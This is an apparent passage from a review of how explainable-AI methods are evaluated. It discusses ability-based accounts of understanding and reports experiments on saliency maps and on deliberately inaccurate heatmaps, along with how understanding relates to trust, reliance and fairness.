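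Speith also recommended that researchers pay more attention to what they are measuring. Someone may understand an explanation, the output it refers to or the model as a whole, and a test of one does not test the others. In the hiring example, the applicant could understand the sentence about her employment gap without understanding why she ranked below another applicant. The 2023 paper had set this question aside, requiring only that understanding concern some aspect of the system. Researchers who followed the recommendation would have to divide the tests of understanding further.

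The full review, *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable AI (XAI) Evaluation*, appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Baer and colleagues cite it as observing that classifications use similar terms with slightly different meanings and group the same measures under different properties. They also cite it, along with the models by Hoffman and colleagues and by Langer and colleagues, as placing understanding before outcomes such as appropriate reliance, which suggests that Speith has kept the basic sequence of the 2023 scheme. Neither these citations nor the talk's abstract indicates whether he found any objective tests of desiderata, so they don't establish whether the gap is real.

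## Does success at one step carry over to the next?

Speith and Langer's three kinds of test follow a single process, in which accurate information should improve understanding, which should help people reach their goals. To check whether either happens, researchers need a way to measure understanding. Speith and Langer proposed one in 2024 with Barnaby Crook, Sara Mann and Astrid Schomäcker.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

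Speith and colleagues say a useful account of understanding in XAI should draw on the disciplines involved, cover the different forms of understanding people need, allow researchers to test for them, and clarify how understanding contributes to desiderata. They argue that an account based on abilities meets all four criteria. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers already use abilities such as explaining and predicting to study understanding, and a person can demonstrate an ability in an experiment.

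They describe six clusters of abilities:

| Ability | In the hiring example | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | The manager knows that "10" is an applicant's rank | Ask what an output means (most studies take this for granted) |
| Assessing | The applicant can tell whether her rejection was reasonable | Choose between equally accurate classifiers that work in different ways |
| Predicting | A careers consultant can say roughly how an applicant will rank | Work out a model's output for a new input |
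| Intervening | A developer can make the rankings fairer | Say which input values must change to alter the output |
| Explaining | The manager can say what led to a ranking | Find the source of a classifier's failure |
| Designing | A developer can specify a fair and accurate system from scratch | Rebuild a neural network by setting its connections by hand |

Speith and colleagues knew of no experiment on designing, but they thought the test in the table was possible in principle. Training a deep neural network would not count as designing, because the developer doesn't specify how the trained network works.

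The abilities form a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining on the same level. The higher ones tend to be more demanding, but people don't have to acquire them in order. For example, a manager may notice an absurd ranking without being able to predict the next one, and an engineer may be able to explain a ranking but know too little about hiring to judge whether it was appropriate.

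An explanation method only has to support the abilities that a stakeholder's goal requires. The rejected applicant has to assess what led to her result to find out whether she was treated unfairly. An auditor who wants to know whether the whole system is fair has to assess statistics about its outputs and predict whether they will stay within the chosen standard of fairness. If the outputs don't meet that standard, a developer has to intervene.

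Equating understanding with abilities is open to two objections. A person might understand a system but lack the words to explain it, or might repeat an explanation without grasping it. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor a lucky guess as predicting, so researchers should ask participants to rephrase explanations and to make predictions about a range of cases. They concede that, on a demanding philosophical view, even a good test of abilities is a fallible sign of understanding. They also leave open which experiments measure each ability best.

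Whether an explanation method looks successful can depend on which ability is tested. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps for image classifiers. The maps helped participants learn about some features the classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

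### Knowing how and knowing that

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), a group of 20 researchers at the universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn, divide understanding differently in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*. They distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is the case, from "enabledness", or knowing how to do something. Each can range from shallow to deep. Many native English speakers, for example, know when to say "I am reading" rather than "I read" but couldn't explain the choice, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. Buschmeier and colleagues think such cases are uncommon for complex actions, because people usually need some comprehension to become more capable.

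The two accounts overlap, since predicting and intervening are forms of knowing how. But Speith and colleagues treat putting knowledge into words as one of six abilities, and some stakeholders may not need it. Buschmeier and colleagues make knowledge that people can put into words one of their two basic types. Their model also covers explanations of any subject, including board games and grammar, and they say that what counts as deep understanding depends on the subject and the person's goal. Researchers using this flexible model to compare two explanation methods would first have to agree on what deep understanding of the AI system involves. The six abilities are closer to a list of tasks that researchers could set.

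At the Dagstuhl seminar, Stumpf and colleagues recommended asking participants how confident they are in each answer, as well as comparing how well participants think they understand a system with how well they actually do. They also advised against relying on a total score, because questions differ in difficulty and a total can hide which parts of the system people have misunderstood.

### Three kinds of saliency map

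Speith, Langer and two colleagues ran an experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, to test how well different evaluations agree. They compared three methods for producing saliency maps. Grad-CAM colours whole areas of an image, LIME picks out separate sections, and guided backpropagation mostly traces the edges of important features.

In the preprint, they report on 168 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images from one class, such as a type of animal, and the saliency map for each. They estimated what percentage of images in that class the classifier would label correctly, then said which of six further images it would get right. Afterwards they rated their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations. The team also scored the maps on seven mathematical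 metrics, covering fidelity, robustness, complexity and how well the highlighted area matched the object's location.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about individual images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
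| Metrics on which the method scored best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation did best on the metrics, but participants estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. None of the differences in trust or satisfaction ratings was statistically significant. A company choosing among the three methods would therefore make a different choice based on the metrics than on the user tasks, and couldn't use the questionnaires to decide. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best on both the ratings and the tasks.

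The disagreement is real but modest. Grad-CAM's advantage in estimating accuracy was two to three percentage points, and on individual images it significantly outperformed only LIME. Part of this advantage may come from the display, because the Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible copy of the image, while the LIME maps had a faint copy and the guided backpropagation maps had none. All participants also saw the original image above the map. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods improved understanding.

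Guided backpropagation's lead on the metrics also depends on how one counts them. It did best on one fidelity metric based on perturbation analysis, which blacks out the pixels a map ranks highest, but worst on another, which restores those pixels to a blurred image. It also did worst, by a wide margin, on robustness, which had only one metric to fidelity's three.

The team then checked whether participants estimated accuracy better for the image classes whose maps had better scores. They tested each of the seven metrics separately for each of the three methods, for a total of 21 comparisons. Twelve were statistically significant, but only five were in the expected direction. In the other seven, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people using Grad-CAM or LIME estimated accuracy better with maps that changed more when the image changed slightly, which counts as a weakness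 on the robustness metric. The most promising metrics were the one that blacks out pixels and the one that compares the highlighted area with the object's location. Each was significant for two of the three methods, both times in the expected direction.

The researchers concluded that these metrics could not replace user studies. That seems right, although the individual associations are weak evidence either way. The scores varied across only 12 classes, and the statistical models accounted for differences between participants but not for differences in how hard the classes were to judge. So a few unusual classes could have produced several of the results.

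### Making explanations less accurate on purpose

Saliency map methods differ in appearance as well as accuracy, so comparing them can't show how much accuracy matters. Baer and colleagues therefore generated explanations that looked alike and differed only in accuracy.

The researchers showed 200 people line graphs and said that an AI sorted them into two classes, though there was no actual AI. Each graph was a random line with either a peak or a valley added at a random place, and its class depended on which of the two it had. A heatmap over the graph marked the part the AI had supposedly used. In the most accurate condition, the heatmap was centred on the peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped with the right one. The heatmap never showed which class was correct, so participants had to work out that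 the shape under it mattered. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the explanations | Participants | Average accuracy of predictions | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

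Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because, although the estimated drop was 6.6 percentage points, the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers ruled out a further drop of 10 points (two extra mistakes in 20 predictions) or more.

Baer and colleagues think this suggests a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. But understanding may instead decline steadily until people are guessing. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, and at 70% participants were already so close to chance that they could hardly do worse. Testing more levels between 70% and 100% would help show which interpretation is right.

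The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When only 70% or 55% of the explanations were correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate explanations thus reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, but even fully correct ones were not enough for everyone to do so. Some participants may have had trouble with the format, since 23 of the 200 described only the heatmap, not the graph beneath it, when asked what pattern the AI used.

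Only 37 of the 200 participants named the true rule. Of the 23 participants who predicted best in the fully correct condition, 12 named it, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. In Buschmeier and colleagues' terms, the other 11 may have had enabledness without much comprehension. Or they may have known more than they wrote in a short answer about an unfamiliar kind of graph. Either way, a researcher who used only the prediction task would have credited them with more understanding than one who asked only for the rule.

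Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. In the 55% condition, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct condition. When explanations were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of .28 to .43 depending on the question. At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. Even in the fully correct condition, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who predicted poorly. This is a problem for evaluators, who usually don't know how accurate their explanations are and may be using the questionnaire to find out whether the explanations work.

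The artificial task allows a causal conclusion because participants had no expertise to rely on, the researchers knew the true rule, and the groups differed only in where the heatmap was. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy can affect understanding but doesn't guarantee it.

The task can't show how accurate explanations need to be in practice. Shifting a heatmap sideways by a fixed amount doesn't reproduce the scattered or biased errors of real explanation methods, and 70% overlap is not the same as a score of 70% on a fidelity metric. Real systems also tend to follow more complicated rules. Since every participant received an explanation, the experiment can't show whether the 70% and 55% versions were useless or worse than no explanation.

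The simulated AI was also always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was correct about the task too. Real models, however, sometimes rely on spurious patterns. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation reveals it.

### From understanding to desiderata

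In 2023, Speith and Langer wrote that researchers rarely tested the assumption that better understanding satisfies desiderata. Baer and colleagues didn't measure whether any desiderata were satisfied. The saliency map experiment did measure trust. Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy best but trusted the classifier no more than the other participants did. This doesn't count against the assumption, because the questionnaire didn't measure whether trust was warranted.

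Baer and colleagues measured outcomes but not whether people understood the AI. In three experiments, participants classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. Incorrect or misleading explanations made them less accurate in all three, and in the architecture experiment they also did worse afterwards, when they worked alone. The explanations may have had these effects by changing how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it.

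Research on saliency maps doesn't fully answer the question either. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of the maps' behavioural effects, includes a study in which maps alone didn't improve diagnoses, but maps shown with the AI's predictions and scores did. The improvement could have come from the predictions. In another study in the review, confidence scores helped people agree with the AI more when it was more confident, but saliency maps did not.

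Baer and colleagues accept that predicting an AI's decisions well doesn't necessarily make people better at working with it. But they regard helping people predict as a minimal requirement for explanations, arguing that explanations that fail to do this in a simple, controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. The abilities account gives a reason to doubt this, because a person can assess an output without being able to predict it. For example, a doctor who sees that a saliency map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray may rightly reject the diagnosis, even if she can't predict the system's output for the next patient.

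On this account, understanding satisfies some desiderata almost automatically. According to Speith and colleagues, the rejected applicant's wish to know whether she was treated fairly is satisfied once she can assess what led to her result. Someone who can assess a decision's fairness can tell whether it was fair, and no experiment is needed to show this. Researchers do need to test whether a different ability, such as predicting rankings, helps people detect unfairness, and whether detecting it leads to fairer decisions. Speith and colleagues named the relation between particular abilities and desiderata as a subject for further research.

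The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that researchers should skip the middle step and address the desiderata directly, because terms such as understanding are so hard to pin down. Speith and colleagues reply that many desiderata require the same abilities, so studying these abilities can help with several goals at once. They also reply that researchers need an independent account of understanding to say how explanations contribute to a goal. This second reply is strongest when an explanation fails and someone has to repair it. If a company only wants to know whether its explanations help managers catch unfair rankings, Krishnan's advice takes less work to follow.

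Stumpf and colleagues are close to her position in one case and far from it in another. For an audit, they list the auditor's actual understanding among the most important measures and call reliance and joint performance irrelevant. For a nurse deciding which patient gets an available intensive care bed, they treat performance and reliance as the main measures and a test of understanding as optional.

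Their design for the intensive care case could still test the link. Nurses choose one of ten patients on their own, then see an AI system's ranking, with or without an explanation, and choose again. The system is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its correct and incorrect rankings, which shows whether nurses follow good advice and resist bad advice. In the optional part, nurses predict how the system would rank further patients, which would let the researchers check whether the nurses who predict best also rely on the system most appropriately.

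Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that understanding improved reliance, because conscientious nurses might do better at both tasks. Comparing the groups with and without explanations would help, since random assignment should spread conscientious nurses evenly between them. If explanations improved both prediction and reliance, that would fit the model, but they might have improved reliance in some other way, perhaps by making nurses more cautious. Researchers could check this by adding a group that receives only a warning that the system makes mistakes. If the warning improved reliance as much as the explanations did, better understanding would probably not be why the explanations helped.
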